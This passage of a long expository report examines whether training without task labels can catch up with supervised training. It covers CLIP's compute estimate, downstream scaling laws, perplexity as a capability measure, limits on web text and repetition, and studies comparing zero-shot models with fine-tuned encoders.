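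Wrong labels are more serious because collecting more of them may not help. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large training set, but a model learns consistent ones. If the shop's clerks misfile 4% of all messages for the same reason, a method that copies them perfectly will make the same errors however large the model is. Testing against held-out labels from the same clerks will not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes. Some experiments have found human labels to be worse than the model's own.

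Labels from one setting can also mislead a model in another. Training a classifier on CLIP's features with labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on similar pictures from other sources. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when the only training data came from a different domain, using a large language model zero-shot to grade text was preferable to fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model slightly improved its grading of conciseness and readability but worsened its grading of factuality.

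Labels collected in the new setting would usually fix this, but their cost alone can make the unsupervised method the better choice.

### CLIP's thousandfold estimate

The CLIP paper also contains one of the few published estimates of how much a method without task labels would need to grow to catch up. Radford and colleagues estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need around 1,000 times more compute to reach the overall state of the art, which was infeasible on 2021 hardware. Zero-shot CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples, while the best system at the time scored 88.4%. CLIP was further behind on many other datasets, and on some specialised tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest car, it could be close to guessing.

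The CLIP estimate went far beyond its evidence, which came from eight models spanning almost a hundredfold range of compute. It also treated the best existing systems as a fixed target, although they could improve too. CLIP's developers used labels during development, repeatedly checking their progress on full validation sets that often had thousands of labelled examples. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic for true zero-shot use. Under the standard that Perez and colleagues proposed for prompts, those labels count as data the method used.

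Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, repeated the experiment with public data and up to two billion image-text pairs. They fitted power laws without a floor to the zero-shot error on ImageNet and found an exponent of 0.16 for OpenAI's models and 0.11 for their own. They attributed the difference to the training data. Raising accuracy from 76.2% to 88.4% would take about 90 times more compute under the first exponent and about 690 times more under the second. A floor would raise both numbers. These figures cover only ImageNet, so they do not refute the original estimate, but they show how much such estimates depend on a small difference in slope.

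Their best zero-shot model reached 78.0%, and they predicted 81.9% for a larger model trained for longer. But results with labels also improved with scale. The error of linear classifiers trained on labelled pictures fell along its own power laws. Models from the same family still did better when fine-tuned with labels, reaching between 82.6% and 88.5% on ImageNet.

Three other systems, BASIC, LiT and CoCa, had reached 85% to 86% zero-shot by then, close to the 2021 target, but all three had used JFT, a private Google collection of labelled pictures. Researchers had matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to categories in JFT. Zero-shot scores had therefore approached the target partly because developers had added labels to pretraining. Cherti and colleagues still expected that models could become competitive without labelled data if models and datasets kept growing, but the evidence available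 by the end of 2022 did not settle the question.

### Predicting scores from prediction error

The best-established scaling laws for language models predict pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

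The shop cares about sorted messages, so a forecast needs a second step from loss to a score on the task. In the best case, the score y depends on the prediction error x through a simple formula such as

y = a · e^(cx) + b

where researchers estimate a, b and c from small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a pattern closely. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend at all.

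Choices that seem harmless could also change the result. In one comparison of models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, RedPajama looked better on the reading test CoQA when researchers measured prediction error on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. Task design also mattered. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Some of this irregularity may be avoidable. Scores on the reading test BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study only because the study's models covered too narrow a range of prediction error.

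Other results are more favourable to prediction. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that loss corresponds to capability across architectures as long as the pretraining data stay the same. For every task tested in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models from 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve, with scores always improving as loss fell. However, these were small models from a single research programme. The link is weaker across training recipes, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss that differ substantially on tasks. A partial explanation, from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is that average loss does not show which tokens a model has learned to predict, and different tasks may depend on different tokens.

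Researchers can also forecast scores directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) did this at Apple with 130 training runs and twelve benchmarks. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for the fit, the forecasts were wrong by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8k, the arithmetic test. This is accurate enough for planning a training run, but the floors in the worked example differ by only 2 points, and forecasting the crossing requires two curves, each with its own error.

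Their formula also has no floor on error, since in principle a perfect model scores 100%. They acknowledge that mislabelled or ambiguous test items make this untrue in practice, and they offer a version with a ceiling on accuracy. If neither method has an error floor, both approach a perfect score, so the formula guarantees that any gap eventually closes, whatever the data show.

Longer forecasts are hardest when small models score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the test easier in small steps, for example by giving the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first fifth. With enough help, small models score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with both help and model size, so a joint formula can predict how a large model will do with no help. On GSM8k, the largest model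 scored 25.9%. Using models with at most a thousandth of its compute, an ordinary scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low, while the hinted law was within 3 points. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

A thousandfold extrapolation, the distance over which CLIP's developers had to guess, can sometimes work. Extrapolating with hints requires a reference solution or a stronger model to supply them, which is easy for arithmetic and harder for tasks without an agreed answer. The method predicts one curve at a time, so predicting a crossing requires extrapolating a supervised method's curve as well.

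### Perplexity as a measure of capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how informative pretraining loss is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. This view is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, and to the premise that labels mostly bring out what a model already knows.

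OpenAI published its own measurements with the proposal. Don't Worry About the Vase's commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The improvements users saw over that period must therefore have come mainly from post-training and from models trained to reason before answering. Loss then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so models could still improve by learning from text.

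Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan illustrated this with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the index values. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

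Loss isolates what a model has learned from predicting text, so it is a useful measure of the unsupervised part of training. But it cannot show whether methods without labels are catching up, because it leaves out most of what labels add. When models with equal loss differ, human labels are not necessarily the cause, because reinforcement learning can use verifiers such as compilers as well as human preferences and answer keys.

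Loss has problems even as a measure of pretraining. OpenAI measured it on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and Lourie and colleagues had found that testing on code instead of other text can reverse which of two models looks better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki listed an unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. They add that developers could manipulate it. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Such manipulation matters more for a safety limit than for research, where nobody gains by making a model look worse.

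### How the benefit of fine-tuning changes with size

If labels only made up for what small models lack, fine-tuning should help less as models grow. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a supervised curve to compare with the unsupervised ones. On every dataset, prediction error after fine-tuning fell as a power law with a floor as models grew. The exponent was 0.40 to 0.51 when training changed all the model's parameters, and 0.31 to 0.40 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only six models, but they suggest that supervised error also keeps falling with scale, and that how fast it falls depends on how the labels are used as well as how many there are.

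An experiment on understanding code supports the idea that small models gain most from fine-tuning. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning three sizes of an open model on 8,454 programs. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then scored 65.1, and the largest, with 32 billion, scored 71.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9 without any training on the task, while GPT-5.4 scored 60.0. Fine-tuning mainly corrected bookkeeping mistakes, such as recording a result in the wrong form, which made up most of the small models' errors. The larger models' remaining errors were more often failures of reasoning, which training on a few thousand examples did not fix.

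The best large model narrowly won without task labels, but a tiny model fine-tuned on labels beat most of the much larger ones. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, since the researchers reported the best version saved during training at each size. The large models had been trained as assistants, so their scores are weak evidence about strictly unsupervised methods.

Labels in a prompt can also make up for a model's smaller size. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compares models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, much like the shop's task. The larger model did better with small and moderate numbers of examples. The smaller one caught up as the prompt grew, partly because the larger one's accuracy eventually fell. Here the larger model gained more from the first labels and the smaller one gained more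 from later ones, so whether labels are less valuable to larger models depends on how many labels there are.

Large models can still gain a great deal from fine-tuning on specialised tasks. *PVminerLLM* (2026) tested models on finding passages in patients' messages and assigning them to a detailed set of categories. With only instructions, Llama 3.3 70B missed many of the finer categories, and adding one or two examples to the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning raised its scores by 35% for the main categories, 85% for the subcategories and 58% for locating the passages. These gains are relative, so they look larger where the starting score was low, but the largest was on the subcategories, whose boundaries the scheme's designers chose themselves.

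## Whether unlabelled text can keep growing

According to a rule of thumb from 2022, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text. Developers can buy more chips, but the amount of text on the web is limited. If text runs short, part of the first premise of the argument from scale fails, and further progress has to come from better use of the same text.

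### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and divided by roughly four bytes per token. Using ranges instead of single numbers, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

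Epoch AI counted only 10% to 40% of web text in its estimate, because much of it is too poor to be useful. It then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. It puts the adjusted stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues also allowed for slower growth in compute, and their median date for using up the stock of text was still 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

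The stock of text is uncertain by a factor of ten, but demand multiplies by 2.4 each year, so this uncertainty shifts the date of a shortage by only about two years and eight months. The same growth means that new sources would not help for long. Social media and private messages might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but the researchers estimated that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would be no better, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

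The demand forecast looks less reliable. Training sets grew quickly for a time. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a comparison of 23 models, gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, from 2023, and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, from 2024. Two more years of growth at 2.4 times a year would have brought the figure to 90 trillion. But *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from August, gives 12.5 trillion tokens, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion, including 1 trillion for further training on the best part of the same corpus. Neither developer is among the largest, and the largest often keep their figures secret, so their training sets may have kept growing at the earlier rate. The steep fall in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 doesn't show whether they did, because OpenAI may have used more text or used it better.

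Epoch AI has become fairly relaxed about the problem. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030* says that finding data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be challenging, but that synthetic and non-text data should make this "surmountable". Neither is human-written text, so the forecast supports continued scaling but not the premise as stated.

### Training on the same text again

The obvious response to a shortage is repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what it costs. One of the largest went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that went once through 178 billion different tokens. The researchers summarised their results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

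effective text = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes to one over about 10.5 times as much. Further passes never raise this above 16 times.

Extra passes over the same text can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't allow for. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where they asked how good a model could get with fixed text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens so that they could approximate this. With the usual training recipe, too many passes made a 300-million-parameter model worse because it overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Larger models didn't solve the problem, as one with 1.4 billion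 parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each.

Two changes helped. The first was to raise weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the usual recipe. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. With an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the estimated limit was 3.17. The usual recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that, though the 5.17 figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to other extrapolations. The best system actually built, which combined five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

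The usual recipe in this comparison already included repetition, so the saving is in addition to the gain from repetition. But it is a one-off, and if training sets would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, a fivefold saving replaces less than two years of growth. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same with more text, but their tests stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 used.

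A newer study suggests that larger models exhaust a fixed text sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to ten passes, depending on how many tokens the model trains on per parameter. When they held the text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. They used one training recipe throughout, though, and heavier weight decay or changing the task from pass to pass might raise these limits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reduced overfitting by hiding some tokens, or by having the model predict from right to left or predict a token several places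 ahead.

### Rewarding a model for thinking about the next word

Another way to use more compute on a fixed body of text is to let the model reason before it predicts. Ordinary pretraining uses the same compute for each token, whether it is "the" or part of the last line of a proof. Two methods from 2025 use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason first, with rewards derived from the text itself.

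Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, call their method RPT. It works as follows:

1. A small model goes through the text and marks the places where the next token is hard to guess. Training uses only those places.
2. At each one, the main model sees the text so far and makes eight attempts. In each, it writes out some reasoning and then a prediction.
3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches how the text continues, and 0 otherwise.
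4. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

RPT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 23.8%, and easier ones from 41.6% to 45.1%. The starting model reached its baseline scores by predicting directly. When it reasoned first without the new training, it got at most 3.3% right, so it had to learn how to reason about text. RPT also raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.9% to 71.1%, and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 36.1% to 39.0%. The paper also reports gains of 7 and about 22 points, but those compare RPT with a model that answered without reasoning.

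RPT is less unsupervised than its reward makes it look, because the starting model had already learned to reason in post-training and the training text consisted of 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tried RPT on a base model or on general text.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did start from base models. Their reward also doesn't require the model to guess the exact word. The model writes a chain of thought, and the reward is the amount by which the thought improves its prediction of the token that comes next:

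reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

The second probability, p̄, comes from a copy of the model that predicts without the thought. The copy is updated slowly, which keeps the baseline fairly stable. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and the model, using the thought, gives it 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A thought that lowers the right token's probability gets a negative reward. The model produces several thoughts at each position, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

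The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics and science. Post-training here means fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning with an answer key.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Same, with more ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Same, with RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| 12 billion parameters, base model | 42.8 | 65.3 |
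| Same, with RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The second and third rows used the same text, so the difference between them comes from the method. RLP needs far more compute per token, but in a separate test it still scored 5.3 points higher than ordinary pretraining that used the same compute and 35 times as much text.

Comparing RLP alone with post-training alone is more relevant to the argument from scale. RLP produced about 63% of the gain that post-training did on the smaller model, and about 82% on the larger one. This is what one would expect if methods without answer keys were catching up, but two models from different families can't establish a trend. Post-training alone still beat RLP alone at both sizes, and combining them did best. On the larger model, RLP's lead over the base model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training, so training with an answer key would have produced much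 of RLP's gain anyway.

The text also wasn't all ordinary prose, since the web portion of RLP's training mix consisted of question-and-answer pairs. But in a smaller experiment, RLP raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 34.2 to 41.7 using academic papers alone, so the method doesn't depend on that format. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) proposes a related method in which the model predicts the whole next segment of an unlabelled text.

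### Text written by models

Models can also write more text to train on. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Some of this output ends up on the web. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), an anonymous blog post, cites a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Training models repeatedly on such text can make their output more uniform, as rare words and ideas drop out, although mixing in human text reduces the damage.

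Whether synthetic text counts as unlabelled depends on what generated it. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, had it generate more text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model performed better than the first. No step used human labels, so the method is strictly unsupervised.

A model that trains on text from a post-trained assistant also learns indirectly from the assistant's human labels, as with GPT-4o's verdicts in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This is true even if the assistant turns an encyclopedia article into questions and answers and the facts come from the article.

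In practice, developers mix the two kinds. About 70% of Motif 3's pretraining corpus comes from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, one of which, Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT, is named for supervised fine-tuning. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a fixed corpus using a model trained with rewards for quality, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model being trained on the text. If the quality reward is based on human judgements, this system uses labels too. Synthetic text may well keep corpora growing past 2028, but if post-trained models write it, the unlabelled share of those corpora will shrink.

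### Rare languages and specialist fields

Most languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues put the filtered web text available for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian on the order of 100 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. The most efficient model for a single pass through that much text has about 7 million parameters. Training larger models on repeated text can cut the loss by more than half, but this takes around 7,000 times the compute. By their formula, no amount of repetition makes 100 million tokens more useful than 1.6 billion distinct ones.

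Some corpora can never grow much. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, built to train models that have no knowledge of later periods. The collection's size limits the size of the models. It provides only 19.2 unique tokens per parameter for a model with 349 million parameters, which is close to the efficient ratio, and the developers had to repeat text for their larger models.

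*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists medical text, mathematics and high-quality code as scarce. In these fields, using the available text better can make up for much of the shortage. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection scored 39.2%.

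A model for Basque or for medicine can use much of what it learns from English web text. It must learn the rest, such as Basque word endings or a hospital's abbreviations, from a small corpus, and a larger model learns little more from that corpus after a few passes. The price of 500 labels depends on finding someone who knows the language or the field, not on how much text exists in it. Labels will therefore probably stay valuable longest in languages and fields with little text, although labels are often hardest to get there.

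## Models given no task labels compared with models trained on them

Researchers can measure how much labels help today by giving the same test to a prompted model and to one trained on labels for the task. Most such studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a large assistant, used zero-shot, with a much smaller encoder. An encoder, such as BERT, reads a whole text and picks a category for it instead of writing a reply, and it usually has at most a few hundred million parameters. These studies compare the options a buyer would choose between, and their results vary widely. In one study, the trained model led by 22 points on one dataset and the prompted model led by 16 on another.

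### Emotions in ten datasets

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested five zero-shot systems on deciding whether a social-media post expresses joy, sadness, anger or fear. It used ten public datasets in five languages, with 12,633 test posts in total. Two of the systems were ordinary language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The other three were decision models, a kind of product that first appeared in September and October 2026. A decision model receives a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of text. Examples include TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI Decisions, which runs on GPT-6 Luna.

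The researchers tested each zero-shot system with four wordings of the question and averaged the scores instead of picking the best wording, which would have required labels. They also fine-tuned two encoders on each dataset's training posts. They scored every system by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for an emotion combines precision (the share of posts assigned to that emotion that belong there) and recall (the share of posts belonging there that the system found).

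Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna all averaged about 71 out of 100, roughly one point below the better encoder's 71.7. Piccolo and colleagues did not call this a tie because the test sets were too small to rule out a true gap of 4 to 5 points. Showing that the gap was under 2 points would have taken at least four times as many test posts. When the team gave larger datasets more weight, the encoder led by 1.3 to 2.2 points, more than chance would easily explain.

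The gap also varies widely between datasets, so an average near zero is a poor guide to any particular one. The three best zero-shot systems beat the encoders by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, and lost by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts. For a dataset outside the study, the researchers' model predicts anything from a 22-point loss for Jev to a 20-point win.

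GoEmotions has 24,802 training posts and BRIGHTER only 1,388, so the supply of labels is one likely reason for the difference. Across the ten datasets, the encoders' advantage tended to grow with the size of the training set, but two Italian datasets with about as few training posts as BRIGHTER had no clear winner. The definitions of the categories may matter as much. GoEmotions began with many more specific positive emotions, all of which count as joy in the four-way version. A system that relies on the everyday meaning of "joy" cannot take this convention into account. Jev labeled 475 of the 2,034 joyful test posts as anger or sadness, while the encoder trained on GoEmotions did so for only 166.

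Someone without labels for a dataset might use an encoder trained on a different one. The best zero-shot systems beat two such encoders by about 15 and 8 points, though the smaller lead may not extend to new datasets. Training on a different dataset could even lower an encoder's score. XLM-EMO, which had already been trained on emotions, averaged 61.6 as downloaded but 59.6 after this further training.

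### How many labels it takes to overtake

To draw a label-budget curve, a researcher trains a model on 100 labels, then on 250, 500 and so on, and plots its score against the number of labels. A horizontal line marks the score of a prompted zero-shot model, and the curve crosses it at the number of labels the trained model needs to match the zero-shot one. The measure goes back to *How many data points is a prompt worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021), which compared learning curves to express a prompt's value as a number of labelled examples.

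Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, drew such curves for five English datasets, with Jev as the horizontal line. At each budget they trained the encoder DeBERTa on five samples of labels. They counted DeBERTa as overtaking Jev only when the 95% interval for its lead was entirely above zero. They did the same for Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, but with three samples and only three budgets. The scores in the table are macro-F1.

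| Dataset and number of categories | Jev, no labels | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needs to pass Jev | Labels Qwen3.5-4B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hate speech (3) | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB, financial sentiment (3) | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6, types of question (6) | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64, requests to a home assistant (64) | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
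| CLINC150, requests to an assistant (150) | 97.8 | 98.0 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, narrowly |

The number of labels needed rises with the number of categories, and Iqbal and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, 2,500 labels provide 833 examples per category when there are three categories, but only 17 when there are 150. Second, Jev is already right most of the time on the datasets with many categories, so it has less room for improvement. Five datasets are too few to separate these explanations, especially as the datasets also differ in subject.

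With 100 labels, a third of the categories in CLINC150 have no example, and DeBERTa scored 76.3 points below Jev. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the same 100 labels, scored 2.6 points below Jev. It can use the names and descriptions of the categories, whereas DeBERTa has to learn from examples what each category is. Many of the labels an encoder needs therefore only provide information that a language model can get from a one-sentence description.

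The two assistant datasets were easier than they look because each system chose among the 18 to 22 categories in the right group, not among all 64 or 150. A working system would have to find the group first, and a simple method for this failed on 6% to 7% of the requests. The main runs also used a separate labelled set of up to 2,994 examples to choose training settings, and by Perez and colleagues' rule those labels count too. When Iqbal and colleagues instead reserved a fifth of each budget for this purpose, DeBERTa overtook Jev within the same ranges as before, but on CLINC150 Qwen3.5-4B matched Jev without overtaking it.

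These results favour labelling for the shop, which has only two categories and an afternoon of the clerk's time. But a company that routes requests to 150 destinations may do as well with a decision model given no labels as with an encoder trained on 15,000 labels.

### Written guidelines, rare categories and unstated meaning

Zero-shot systems do best when the categories mean what an ordinary reader would take them to mean. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with encoders that other projects had fine-tuned, using texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. On the sentiment of parliamentary speeches (three categories), most of the language models matched or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 examples. The trained encoders beat most of the language models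 on the genre of web pages (eight categories) and on topics (17 or 22). The researchers' explanation is that anyone can recognise a negative speech, while labelling genres and topics means following written guidelines.

The strongest language models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, still did better overall than the trained encoders, with average ranks of 2.3 and 2.4 across all the test sets, compared with 3.2 for the encoders. The encoders' clearest win, on genre in the South Slavic languages, came from sets of only 80 texts, from which annotators had removed hard cases. The topic encoders are also doubtful evidence for the value of human labels, because they probably learned from a language model's labels. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues cite the projects that produced them as examples of using a language model to annotate text.

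Errors at Walmart fit the same explanation. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey comments into 16 topics and examined 100 that GPT-3.5 got wrong and a trained encoder got right. In 42 of them, GPT-3.5 had chosen too general a category. For example, it put a comment about information on working hours under communication, while Walmart files such comments under shifts. The encoder, trained on 21,000 comments, scored 96, while GPT-3.5 scored 79 without examples and 83 with the best prompt. GPT-3.5 was years out of date when the paper appeared in October 2026, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence about current models. The researchers estimated the cost of human annotation at about $11,000, while running GPT-3.5 without examples on 10,000 comments cost $16.

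Trained models had a clear lead in a political science test because the categories were specialised and labels were plentiful. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) used a database of terrorist incidents, each labelled with one or more of nine attack types. The trained models learned from 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and then classified later ones. A prediction counted as correct only if all nine yes-or-no answers were right. On a sample of 2,000 events, the three trained models scored 79.7%, 75.8% and 72.9%. The best of six zero-shot models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 65.9%, and the worst scored 31.1%. Meher used one prompt with no worked examples and chose the cheaper commercial models, so a stronger model with a more careful prompt would probably have come closer.

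The ranking changes under macro-F1, which gives hijackings the same weight as bombings. Gemini 3 Flash scored 60.2, ahead of one trained model's 58.0 and close to another's 61.0. The training data contain 83,710 bombings but only 613 hijackings. Even a very large dataset can have few labels for its rare categories, and a zero-shot model is more competitive on those categories.

A category can also be hard because people express it indirectly. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) classified 900 Reddit comments on three false or misleading claims by whether each comment showed belief in the claim, corrected it or did neither. The encoder RoBERTa, trained on at most 720 labelled comments per run, reached a macro-F1 of 62, while the best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 50. Most of the lead came from comments showing belief, where RoBERTa's F1 was 52 and no zero-shot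 model with balanced results exceeded 34. People who correct a claim tend to cite evidence or contradict it outright, whereas belief often appears only as anger or sarcasm.

A single annotator decided every label in the Reddit study, so RoBERTa may have learned that person's idea of belief and then been tested against it. Better descriptions closed some of the gap. Replacing general category names with names specific to the claim raised one model's score on the environmental claim from 31 to 54, although scores on other topics rose less.

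### Extracting passages and searching documents

Extraction requires a model to find and mark passages, not just choose from a list. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares nine language models with two smaller BERT encoders at finding clinical terms in Japanese texts. Before fine-tuning, all nine scored below both encoders. The best, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, had an F1 of 33.7 under a lenient scoring rule and 21.8 under a stricter one. After fine-tuning on labeled data, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both encoders.

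In document search, the labels are usually pairs of a query and a document that answers it. A dense retriever turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), developers typically train one on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. In *xPRT*, Khanna, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note that such pairs are prohibitively expensive outside a handful of well-resourced fields, so researchers have a strong reason to look for methods that need none.

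*Revela* (2025) trains a retriever through next-token prediction on raw text. On CoIR, a code-search benchmark, it beat a supervised retriever with 7 billion parameters by 2.8 points, although the supervised model had seen query-document pairs that covered Revela's training text. The supervised model was a general-purpose retriever, so the result shows that training on raw text can beat training on labels from other kinds of search, but not that it can beat training on code-search labels.

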